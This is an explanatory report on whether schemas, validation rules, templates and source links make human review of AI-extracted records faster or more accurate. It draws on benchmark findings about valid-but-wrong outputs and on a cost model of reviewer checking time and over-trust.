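# Human review of constrained AI outputs: do schemas and rules make checking more efficient?

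## What is a constrained output, and what does a reviewer do with it?

In human review of constrained AI outputs, a language model answers in a fixed form and a person checks the answer before anyone relies on it. The form may be a set of typed fields, a template, or text with links to its sources. Typical jobs are copying line items from invoices, sorting customer messages into categories, and collecting figures from research papers. Engineers adopted fixed forms mainly so that other software could read the model's output. That doesn't mean the forms make human checking faster or more accurate. They could even do harm, if reviewers accept orderly answers more readily than they should.

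A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model writes by adding one token, then repeating the calculation on the longer text. This process does not guarantee a particular format, so a model asked for three numbers may return a paragraph.

### A trial record as an example

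Suppose that a team gathers results from clinical trials and uses a language model to fill in one short record per trial report. One report (an invented one) contains these sentences: "We randomised 412 adults, 207 to the new drug and 205 to placebo. The primary outcome was relapse within 12 months." The team wants the total number of people randomised and the number in each arm, an arm being a group that receives one of the treatments. It also wants the primary outcome, the main result that the trial set out to measure, chosen from a fixed list, and a quotation that supports the numbers. Its schema looks like this:

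```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "total_randomised": {"type": "integer"},
    "arm_sizes": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "integer"}},
    "primary_outcome": {"enum": ["death", "relapse", "symptom score",
                                 "quality of life", "other"]},
    "supporting_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["total_randomised", "arm_sizes",
               "primary_outcome", "supporting_quote"],
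  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. This one is written in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, which is a plain text format that pairs names with values. The counts must be whole numbers, the outcome must be one of five phrases, and the quotation must be either text or nothing (null). The output must contain all four fields and no others.

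Allowing null lets a field stay empty when the report has no suitable sentence. This matters because OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's current guide for developers, requires every field to be present and warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. A good record for the invented report contains 412, 207, 205, "relapse" and the first of the two sentences.

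### Four kinds of constraint

Besides schemas, three other kinds of constraint matter here: validation rules, fixed templates and required source links.

A validation rule is an automatic check on content that runs after generation. The team could check that the arm sizes add up to the total (207 + 205 = 412) and that any quotation occurs word for word in the report. JSON Schema cannot express either rule. A permitted range can go in the schema or among the rules, depending on the vendor. OpenAI's guide lists minimum and maximum values among the limits that a schema may contain. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's equivalent page for its Claude models, the software removes the limit from the schema, adds it to the field's description as guidance for the model, and can then check the finished answer against it.

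An output is valid if it obeys the schema and rules, and correct if it matches the source or the facts. A valid output can still be incorrect. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

A fixed template sets the wording and order of a text and leaves gaps for the model to fill. The trial team could ask for "The trial randomised [number] people; the primary outcome was [outcome]" and get prose in which each fact always appears in the same place.

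A source link points from a value or phrase in the output to the passage or data field it came from. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one way to produce these links. The service splits a document into sentences and returns each claim with the cited passage and its position (character positions for plain text, page numbers for PDF files). The quotation field in the trial record is weaker because the model writes the quotation itself and could misquote, which is why the team needs its word-for-word rule. Anthropic's service does not accept citations and a JSON schema in the same request. Its documentation suggests asking for one line per field, with a citation on each, and then turning the lines into a record, but says the service does not guarantee a value or a citation for every field. A *required* source link therefore needs a validation rule that sends back any field without one.

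### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding means generating text while blocking every token that would break the schema. The model first scores the possible next tokens as it would without a schema. Software then checks each candidate against the schema and the text so far, and sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero. It draws one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

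Take the moment when the output has reached the colon after `total_randomised`. Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "412", 0.25 to "about", 0.15 to "207" and 0.10 to "four". Only a whole number may stand there, so "about" and "four" drop to zero, and the other two share what is left: 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 for "412" and 0.15/0.65 = 0.23 for "207". In general, let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let m(t) be 1 if the schema permits t at this point and 0 if it does not. The software draws from

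p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(u) · p(u),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The wrong number, 207, has become likelier along with the right one, since the mask m depends only on form.

The set of blocked tokens changes at each step. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), which introduced a widely used method, illustrates this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is blocked. If the software draws ".2" first, only "42" and "1" are allowed next, because a second decimal point would break the pattern. If it draws "1" first, only "A" is still blocked.

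Testing the whole vocabulary at every step is slow because real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens (50,257 in the model Willard and Louf timed). Their method lists the tokens allowed at each stage of the pattern beforehand, so the program only has to look up the list during generation. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a version that turns the schema into a grammar, which can track brackets nested to any depth. At the time, preparing a typical new schema took under ten seconds, and a complex one took up to a minute.

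Asking for a format in the prompt differs from constrained decoding because every token stays available. Developers began with such requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities*, trace the history through LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. LangChain first paired format requests with code that parsed the reply, then added code to retry or repair bad replies, and this code grew from about 80 lines to more than a thousand. Vendors also offered fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired format, and later constrained decoding.

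In OpenAI's launch figures, training alone brought its new model to 93% on an internal test of complicated schemas, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. In *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracted lots from auction catalogues, the larger models did reasonably well with instructions only, but the compressed models run on local machines produced no valid JSON without constrained decoding.

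The guarantee does not cover every output. If the model refuses to answer or reaches the length limit, its output may not match the schema, and Anthropic's documentation notes that a phrase from a fixed list can be capitalized differently. Vendors also support only part of JSON Schema. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, a 2026 study of nine models working from prompts alone, leaves vendors' structured-output features out of its comparison partly because they differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. Large schemas can also fail. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the features from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and got no valid output for company filings with a schema of 369 fields.

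*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference using a small model and thousands of real schemas. On the easier schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub, the model produced valid output for 65% on its own and 86% with Guidance, the strongest open tool on that set. On the hard ones, it did so for 13% on its own and 41% with Guidance. Schemas that a tool rejected or could not process in time counted as failures. The trial schema, with four flat fields, is far simpler than the hard schemas.

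Blocking can also change the content. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write "89,000" where the format requires "89000". With the comma blocked, it might write "890000" instead. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that blocking should do no harm when the prompt asks for the same format that the grammar enforces, because it then removes only invalid outputs. The paper accepts that a model made to reason inside JSON can do worse than one that reasons in free text.

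### The reviewer's task

The reviewer receives the report and the record, which is often an AI-prefilled form, meaning a form whose fields the AI has already filled in. For each field, the reviewer finds the relevant passage in the report, compares it with the value, and accepts, edits or rejects the value. Some fields take little more than a glance at the right sentence, but others require judgement. For example, the reviewer may have to choose between the numbers of people screened, randomised and analysed, or decide whether "relapse within 12 months" belongs under "relapse" or "other".

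Time, missed errors and false alarms measure how well the review goes. Time is best counted per record and should include finding the passage and any editing. A missed error is a wrong output or field that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct one that the reviewer rejects or changes.

Suppose the model fills in 400 fields and gets 20 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. (The error rate is always the share that is wrong *before* review.) The reviewer accepts 6 of the 20 wrong values (missed errors, 30%) and rejects 19 of the 380 correct ones (false alarms, 5%). If the reviewer corrects the other 14 errors and introduces no new ones, 1.5% of the fields are still wrong after review.

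Any of these measures can mislead on its own. A reviewer who accepts everything takes almost no time, raises no false alarms and is right about 95% of the fields, but catches no errors. Rejecting everything would catch every error but save no work.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to overlook what it does not mention, without adequate checking. A reviewer shows it by passing "412" because the box already holds a number, or by failing to notice a third arm that the record leaves out. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Automation bias is one cause, but a careful reviewer can also accept a wrong output after misreading the report.

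Calibrated trust matches how often the AI is right on a given kind of case. If a model gets 99% of totals right but only 80% of primary outcomes, a reviewer with calibrated trust spends more of the available time checking the outcomes. Being equally suspicious of both would be poorly calibrated and would slow the review.

### What users wanted from constraints

*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows what people expected from output constraints before the large vendors guaranteed them. It surveyed 51 users of an internal tool for trying out prompts at a large technology company, over two weeks in the autumn of 2023. More than half (58.8%) were software engineers, and most respondents had extensive experience writing prompts. The researchers asked each person for three real cases in which constraining a model's output would be necessary or useful, then sorted the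 resulting 134 cases by what the respondent wanted. A case could belong to more than one category.

| What the respondent wanted | Share of the 134 cases |
|---|---|
| A standard or custom format or template | 26.1% |
| A choice from a predefined list | 23.9% |
| Valid JSON with a custom schema | 16.4% |
| A given length | 16.4% |
| No forbidden terms, items or actions | 8.2% |
| Grounded and truthful content | 8.2% |
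| A given style, tone or persona | 6.7% |

Four smaller groups, such as keeping to a topic or to one dialect of a programming language, each made up less than 5%. Respondents mostly wanted outputs to follow constraints exactly, but accepted an approximate match on length and style. Some said that a few examples in the prompt already produced the right fields fairly well, but still wanted a formal guarantee. OpenAI offered one in August 2024, and Anthropic followed with a public test version in November 2025, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists "No Structured Output" among nine poor practices in software that calls a language model.

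Liu and colleagues grouped the benefits that respondents named into six for developers and six for users. For developers, constraints would reduce trial and error in writing prompts, which by one account could save "dozens of hours of work per week", and would remove the need for much of the code that cleans up bad replies. For users, respondents mentioned text that fits its place on the screen, a consistent length and format, fewer privacy problems and more trust.

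The twelve benefits in Liu and colleagues' summary do not include faster checking by a person. The closest is consistency, since one respondent worried that too much variety would overwhelm the user. Trust is also on the list, but more trust helps a reviewer only when the output deserves it. As Liu and colleagues point out, the respondents were experienced staff at a single company. The survey recorded their hopes and did not measure anyone's performance. Geng and colleagues describe structured outputs as something that machines often consume, in contrast to ordinary text meant for people to review. Any help for the reviewer was at most a by-product of the design, and it needs separate evidence.

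This report examines the claim that constraints support human judgement without replacing it. Constraints support judgement if they help reviewers spend less time for the same number of missed errors, or miss fewer errors in the same time. They undermine it if tidy answers lead reviewers to accept more wrong values. They replace it if rules alone let through no more errors than rules and a reviewer together, which is most plausible where a rule is enough to determine whether an answer is correct.

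## Which errors can schemas and rules catch, and which do they leave to people?

A schema checks only the form of a record, and most validation rules compare one part of the record with another. Neither can catch a value that has the right form and is consistent with the other fields but differs from the source.

### One trial record, error by error

Suppose the trial team's next report, also invented, contains these sentences: "We randomised 421 adults, 210 to the new drug and 211 to placebo, and analysed 398. The primary outcome was relapse within 12 months. Recruitment was slow, so we stopped the trial early." The team keeps its schema, sum rule and word-for-word rule for quotations.

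| What the model does wrong | Schema | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the total as "four hundred and twenty-one" | Blocks it | Not needed |
| Gives a total of 398 with arms of 210 and 211 | Lets it through | Sum rule rejects it |
| Gives a total of 398 with arms of 199 and 199 | Lets it through | Let it through |
| Lists the arms as 211 and 210 | Lets it through | Let it through |
| Picks "death" as the primary outcome | Lets it through | Let it through |
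| Backs the numbers with the sentence about relapse | Lets it through | Let it through |
| Leaves out the early stopping | Lets it through | Let it through |

The sum rule rejects the total of 398 because 210 + 211 = 421. It does not show which of the three numbers is wrong, and it catches errors only when they make the numbers inconsistent. If the report also gives the number analysed in each arm (199 and 199, say), a model may copy those numbers and their total instead of the numbers randomised. The rule would accept all three wrong numbers because 199 + 199 = 398.

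A sum check can't catch numbers swapped between arms, because the total stays the same. The schema stores the numbers as an unlabeled list, so even a reviewer with the report open has to know which arm the team wanted first. Separate named fields would make the order clear, but a swap would still pass the sum check. Similarly, the quotation rule confirms that a sentence is in the report, but not that the sentence supports the numbers.

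The record omits the early stopping for another reason. The schema has no field for it and doesn't allow extra fields, so a reader won't learn that the trial ended early even if every value in the record is correct. A free-text summary might have mentioned it. A reviewer who checks the record field by field has nothing to compare with the third sentence of the report, and may never read that sentence.

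### How often valid records are wrong

On the 5,000 questions about text passages in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.97% of the time. However, only 82.5% of the values were correct, and only 48.6% of the records were correct throughout. One wrong value makes a record wrong, so if each value independently had an 82.5% chance of being correct, a record with four values would be entirely correct only 46% of the time.

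The scoring probably overstates the problem. The benchmark marks "United States" wrong where the answer key has "American", and marks correct list items wrong if they are in a different order. Its models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the company that built the benchmark ranks its own model in it. But some of the errors are real and hard to see. In one meeting transcript, the speakers put a product's target market at ages 15 to 35, but a model returned 25 to 35, which no range rule would reject.

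Outputs that obey a schema can still have the wrong content. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of outputs written to schemas, annotators reviewed 100 drafts that all obeyed their schemas. They edited 77 and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%), though some edits may have improved the wording without fixing a fact. In one domain of *ExtractBench*, models produced valid output 90% of the time but passed the content test only 12.5% of the time.

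These figures do not show how enforcing a schema affects errors. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested this by comparing the same small models with and without enforcement. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) each answered 1,000 generated problems, such as short sums and puzzles about who holds a key. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other constrained decoding enforced a schema.

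| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | Under 0.1% |

Enforcing the schema removed the invalid outputs but did not raise the share that was both valid and correct. Some of the invalid outputs had contained the right answer. Counting those as correct, the models were right 19.7% of the time with the prompt alone and 11.0% with the enforced schema.

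A second test gave one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 requests to put a meeting in a calendar. All the output was valid in both conditions, but the meeting details were right 91.5% of the time with the prompt alone and 48.0% with the schema enforced. Nearly all the extra failures were wrong durations. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model entered the right date, time, person and topic, but a length of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept that, and so would any sensible range rule, since some meetings last three hours.

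Another of the models, SmolLM2, however, became more accurate under the schema, because it wrote such poor JSON without one. Ray also found that a model could do better by solving the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards. All of these models are tiny by current standards and did badly at the puzzles, so the percentages are a poor guide to larger ones.

### What a failed check means

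A correct answer can still fail a check. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* examined 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to follow schemas written in Pydantic, a Python library for describing data and setting rules for it. The questions came from two public test sets, one on general knowledge and one on company finance. The prompt included the schema, and the program sent each failed reply back to the model with the error message, up to three times.

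Failure rates ran from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. The most common fault (60.5%) was JSON wrapped in Markdown code markers. Removing the markers let 48% of the wrapped replies pass. Most of the others had a second fault, usually a text that was too long. With retries, 948 of the 973 runs finished, so a reviewer at the end of such a process would see hardly any of these faults.

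The study did not test whether the answers were correct, and some of the rejected ones probably were. For an entity named after a street address, one model wrote the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but broke a rule that required identifiers to start with a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times on length alone, mostly by a small margin. One field, for example, had a limit of 250 characters, and the rejected texts had 251 to 315. All 18 passed when the limits were raised. A rule can therefore reject a correct answer, and a retry may then make the model rewrite it.

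Passing a check can also mean little if the check is weak. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Every output was well-formed JSON, so software could parse it, but none met the data contract, the agreed schema listing the sections each summary had to contain. The model left out required parts or returned empty lists, so a crew could open a summary and find no events or pending tasks even though the log contained some.

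The engineers checked whether each output field's value already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, entry numbers, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. In the new design, software copies those fields from the log. The model answers only narrow questions, such as which section an entry belongs in, and ties each answer to an entry number. Software then combines the copied fields and the model's answers into the summary. If the model outputs a different value for a copied field, the program keeps the log's value and records the mismatch.

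On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries that met the contract rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts where the operator had logged no system conditions and the program had left those sections blank. The engineers changed the program to state in those sections what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73%. Further fixes of the same kind raised it to 100%. Microsoft does not report how often the model's classifications were right. The copied fields match the log by design, so a reviewer could skip them and spend the time checking the classifications.

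### Errors that a constraint can cause

Some wrong values exist only because the schema requires a value. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models questions whose answers were not in the input. In one set, the models were asked how people had reacted to social media posts, but they saw only the posts and the number of likes and replies, not the text of any reply. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its free-text answers and in 100% of its answers under a schema with required fields. Nine other models also did so in 100% of their answers under the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 never invented anything under that schema, because it ignored the format and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields.

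The type of field affected whether the model invented an answer. In a second set, support tickets noted that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 still chose a value for the customer's mood in all 20 trials, from a list without an option for "unknown". It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote that none was available. A text field lets a model report that information is missing, but a fixed list allows this only if its designer adds an option for it. Telling models in the prompt not to infer the mood worked well in free text, but when the fields were required it made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tested with this instruction.

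The trial schema has the same weakness. It lets the quotation be null but not the total, so if a report gives only the number analysed, the model cannot record that the number randomised is missing and will probably enter the number analysed, 398, instead. The list of outcomes includes "other" but not "not stated". *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, tells models in its prompt to fill such a field with the first option on the list, unless the schema names a default. The first option in the trial schema is "death", so a model following that instruction would enter "death" when the report did not state the outcome.

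Minimum lengths for lists cause a related error. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 558 real documents and asked for lists of items, such as the requests in an email. When a document held fewer items than the schema's minimum, models shown the minimum listed too many items 55.4% of the time, up from 34.5% with no minimum. When constrained decoding enforced the minimum, they did so 90.1% of the time. In one case, an email contained a single request but the schema required three, and the model returned the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

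All three entries occur in the email, so a rule like the trial team's quotation check would pass them. About half of the surplus entries passed such a check. Retries made matters worse. When the program sent one model's too-short lists back with the error message, the share of those cases in which it listed too many items rose from 10% to 69%, though its first answer had often been right. Minimums of two or more are rare in real schemas, but a minimum of one is fairly common. On documents with no true item, enforcing a minimum of one raised the share of lists with a made-up or irrelevant entry from 34.9% to 82.4%.

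A constraint can also stop a model from gathering the facts it needs. Many applications let a model call tools by writing a request in a special format, which software then carries out, for example by running a web search. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models tasks that needed outside information, such as looking into a buyer's company. Six open-weight models called a tool in every session when no schema applied and in none when the software also enforced a JSON schema. Even a schema with one to three fields had this effect. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model tested, kept calling its tools.

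The cause was in the software that ran the models. In the Qwen family, a tool call begins with an angle bracket, but a JSON record must begin with a brace, so the mask that enforced the schema also blocked tool calls. The output still looked complete. One model filled the field for a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others returned empty lists. Letting the models use tools first, and applying the schema in a separate step without tools, restored tool calls to 100%. Each model ran only five rounds per condition, but a drop from all to none across six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

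### Are poor schemas to blame?

Designers can fix most of the errors in these experiments without giving up the schema, by dropping the minimum length, allowing a field to be empty or separating tool use from formatting. That supports the argument that careless schemas and immature software are to blame, and that constraints themselves do little harm. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 made nothing up once the schema let it report missing evidence. But all nine open-weight models still made things up in at least 60% of trials, so a better schema helps only if the model makes use of it.

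Research on reasoning tasks suggests the same for strong models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. In six open-weight models, just asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat afterwards recovered most of the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text on all three subjects. GPT-5.4-nano lost two points on science and improved on the other two subjects, although its accuracy fell sharply when the software enforced formats other than JSON.

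Researchers disagree about where the loss in performance arises. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three open-weight models for JSON lowered their scores little or not at all, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Even the best models can lose points. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, which suggests that easier tests can hide the effect.

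Copying a number out of a report takes much less reasoning than competition mathematics, so enforcing a schema should reduce accuracy less. The one direct comparison is consistent with this. When *The Structured Output Benchmark* turned on schema enforcement for three models reading meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The reply is therefore largely right that enforcement does little damage when a capable model is extracting data. But even a good schema cannot correct a misreading. The best of the three models still got only 27% of its values right on those transcripts, which were the hardest material in the benchmark.

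### How often real programs check

All this assumes that somebody wrote the rules and that software enforces them. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source agentic systems, which are programs that let a language model choose some of their actions. They found 496 call sites, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. For each call site, one AI agent used only a description of the task to work out what the program should check. Another agent listed what the code did check, and human reviewers went over the results.

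The code enforced 78% of all the constraints in the programs. However, 67% of those that applied to the request itself were only instructions to the model, and the code did not test whether the model had followed them. Code could easily have checked 268 of these. One trading program asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

The checks also fell short of what the tasks needed. Although 82% of call sites had some check both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every expected constraint, and 63% of all expected constraints were at least partly unmet. Deciding which constraints to expect takes judgement, so another team would get somewhat different figures, but the gap is wide. Weng and colleagues attribute much of it to programs that check the form of a reply but not its meaning. Code for extracting and tidying replies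 was about five times as common as code for comparing a value with a permitted list or range. STORM, a research tool, uses a model to check whether a topic is acceptable and rejects the topic only if the model's reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

These systems mostly do work other than filling in records, and 71% of their model outputs went only to software or other models, without a person seeing them first. For the outputs that people do review, a constraint written in a prompt may not be enforced, so the trial team's reviewer can skip the addition only if the program performs it.

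### What is left for the reviewer

Schemas and rules can remove visible faults in two ways. A check can reject a bad output and a retry can repair it, which lowers the number of errors. Alternatively, constrained decoding can prevent a visibly broken output but lead the model to write a valid wrong value instead, which leaves as many errors as before and makes them harder to see. Either way, a larger share of the remaining errors should be plausible values that reviewers can catch only by checking the source.

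That conclusion is an inference. Ray's comparison comes closest to testing it. Invalid outputs almost disappeared, while valid but wrong ones rose by 39 percentage points. But software judged the outputs, and no human reviewers saw them. *The Structured Output Benchmark* argues, with examples, that invented values are harder to detect inside JSON fields than in free text. Experiments with reviewers are needed to find out whether people overlook such errors more often.

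For the trial record, the reviewer no longer has to look for numbers written as words or arm sizes that do not add up to the total. Skimming the record will reveal few of the other errors, because an incorrect total of 398 with arms of 199 and 199 looks as consistent as the correct figures. The reviewer has to check the report to see which group of people each number counts, which arm comes first and what the primary outcome was. The reviewer would learn that the trial stopped early only by also reading parts of the report that no field refers to.

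## How can checking become faster without letting more errors through?

A reviewer who compares a record with its source has to decide when to stop looking. Stopping early saves time but leaves more errors in the record. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this decision. The model separates two ways a schema could shorten a review. The schema could make errors easier to find, or it could make the reviewer believe there are fewer of them.

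### Checking as a search

Lijo treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. If there is one, the chance that the reviewer finds it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find. With κ = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before.

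If every glance at a page has the same chance p of landing on the error, the chance of still having missed it after n glances is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. This formula describes random search, in which the eye may return to places it has already covered. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, credits a version for human vision to a 1960 paper by Krendel and Wodinsky.

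The rest of the model uses a few more symbols. Their values come from Lijo's worked case, in which a missed error takes ten hours to fix.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Error rate, counted per record | Varies |
| V | Minutes spent checking one record | The reviewer's choice |
| κ | Average time to find an error that is there | 5 minutes |
| R | Time to repair an error that the reviewer finds | 10 minutes |
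| c | Later cost of a missed error | 600 minutes |
| q† | Error rate below which checking does not pay | 0.85% |
| m | How many times too low the reviewer's estimate of q is | 1 if the estimate is right |

### The best time to stop

The expected cost of a record, in minutes, is the checking time plus the cost of repairing errors that the reviewer finds and the later cost of those that the reviewer misses:

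V + q · s(V) · R + q · (1 − s(V)) · c.

Finding an error costs R instead of c, a saving of c − R, or 590 minutes in Lijo's case. One more minute of checking raises the chance of finding an error that is there by about e^(−V/κ)/κ. The expected saving from that minute is therefore q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ. The reviewer should continue while this is more than the one minute it costs, and stop when

q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ = 1.

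Now write q† for κ/(c − R). The equation becomes e^(−V/κ) = q†/q, and taking logarithms gives the best checking time,

V* = κ ln(q/q†).

If q is below q†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's case, q† = 5/590, or about 0.85%. (Establishing that an error rate is really that low takes hundreds of clean audits.)

The share of records still wrong after review is q · e^(−V/κ), where q is the original error rate and V is the checking time. At the best checking time, this equals q · q†/q, so the original error rate cancels out and the share is q†.

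| Error rate before review | Best checking time | Records still wrong | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% | 100% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 2.8% |

Until the AI is good enough to use unchecked, a better AI makes the work faster but does not make the finished records more accurate, because the reviewer responds to the lower error rate by checking less. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves κ ln 10, or 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above q†. Reducing the number of wrong records requires a lower q†, which would come from easier checking, quicker repairs or a larger penalty for missed errors.

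The same holds for validation rules. A rule that halves the error rate from 10% to 5% saves 3.5 minutes of checking per record and leaves the same 0.85% of records wrong. But rules tend to remove the obvious errors, and the others may take longer to find. If κ rises from 5 to 7 minutes as the error rate halves, the best checking time still falls, from 12.3 to 10.1 minutes, but the share of wrong records rises to 1.2%. Because the remaining errors take longer to find, further checking stops being worth the time while more of them are left, even for a careful reviewer.

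### Easier to find, or only easier to believe

A schema lowers κ if it helps the reviewer find errors faster. In the trial record, separate named fields for the two arms would do this, as would a link from each number to the sentence it came from.

A schema causes over-trust if its tidy records lead the reviewer to underestimate the error rate. A reviewer who believes the error rate is q/m when it is really q checks for κ ln m minutes less than the best time, so the share of wrong records that get through is m times as high as it would be at the best time.

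Both changes shorten the review. The following table applies Lijo's formulas to a 10% error rate. The halved κ is illustrative, not measured.

| Situation | Checking and repair time per record | Records still wrong | Total with later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer knows the error rate, κ = 5 | 13.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| Errors are twice as easy to find, κ = 2.5 | 8.9 minutes | 0.42% | 11.4 minutes |
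| Reviewer believes the error rate is 1%, κ = 5 | 1.0 minute | 8.5% | 51.8 minutes |

The over-trusting reviewer (m = 10) saves about 12 minutes, of which 11.5 are checking time and the rest is repair time, because the reviewer finds fewer errors to repair. But 7.6 more records in every hundred are wrong, which adds 45.8 minutes per record later on, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Judged by review time alone, over-trust would look like the best of the three situations.

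In general the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), as long as the reviewer still does some checking. For m = 10, that requires an error rate above 8.5%. At lower error rates the reviewer does not check at all, and the loss is smaller (15.6 minutes at an error rate of 5%). Overestimating the error rate leads to a smaller loss than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes 7 minutes per record.

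A real schema might well both lower κ and make reviewers underestimate the error rate. Suppose it halves κ. With the numbers in the table, the share of wrong records returns to 0.85% if reviewers underestimate the error rate by a factor of two. The schema is still worth having until they underestimate it by a factor of about five and a half, at which point the whole gain, counting later costs, is gone.

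A schema that makes checking easier can improve a review and also make it longer. At an error rate of 1%, just above q†, halving κ raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because checking that was hardly worthwhile before is now worth more time.

### The break-even defect cost

Choosing between a faster review and a more accurate one requires a price for missed errors, which organisations often do not know. Lijo's answer is to calculate the price at which the decision would change. The break-even defect cost is the downstream cost of one extra missed error at which the time saved is cancelled out:

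break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra missed errors per task.

In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. That is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes saved for each extra error. The tool therefore saves time overall if a missed error takes less than ten hours to deal with, and loses time if it takes more. An organisation only needs to know whether the time is above or below ten hours, not the exact figure.

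Lijo defines the measure for comparing work done with and without AI, but the same division can compare two forms of one record. For the over-trusting reviewer above, it gives a break-even figure of 12.3/0.076, or about 160 minutes. Each missed error loses 600 minutes in that case, so the faster review loses more time than it saves. If a form makes errors easier to find, and review becomes both faster and more accurate, no break-even figure is needed. If a form makes review slower but more accurate, it is worthwhile only if a missed error loses more time than the break-even figure.

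The calculation requires an independent audit of the finished records from both versions, because the reviewers' own counts leave out the errors they missed. It does not depend on the search model.

### When the assumptions fail

The search model assumes that a record has at most one error that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve, that repairs always work, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer accounts for the full later cost, decides in advance how long to check, and keeps reading for that long even after finding an error.

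The exponential curve probably fits a long report better than a short record. A reviewer can go through four fields in order and finish, which Kee calls systematic search. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) worked out the best inspection speeds for it, again by weighing time against errors. The paper treats random search as a lower bound on inspectors' performance and systematic search as an upper bound. A reviewer who completes the list and recognises every error on sight misses nothing, so the floor of 0.85% no longer applies.

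Lijo also tried one curve on which searching becomes more productive over time and another on which it becomes less productive. The logarithmic formula failed on both, and the share of wrong records changed with the error rate. Still, over-trust did not make the review slower or more accurate in any of 12 comparisons. Lijo proves that this holds for any detection curve, since a reviewer who expects fewer errors also expects less benefit from each extra minute. Letting the reviewer stop at the first error changes little at low error rates. The share of wrong records is then 0.84% at an error rate of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%.

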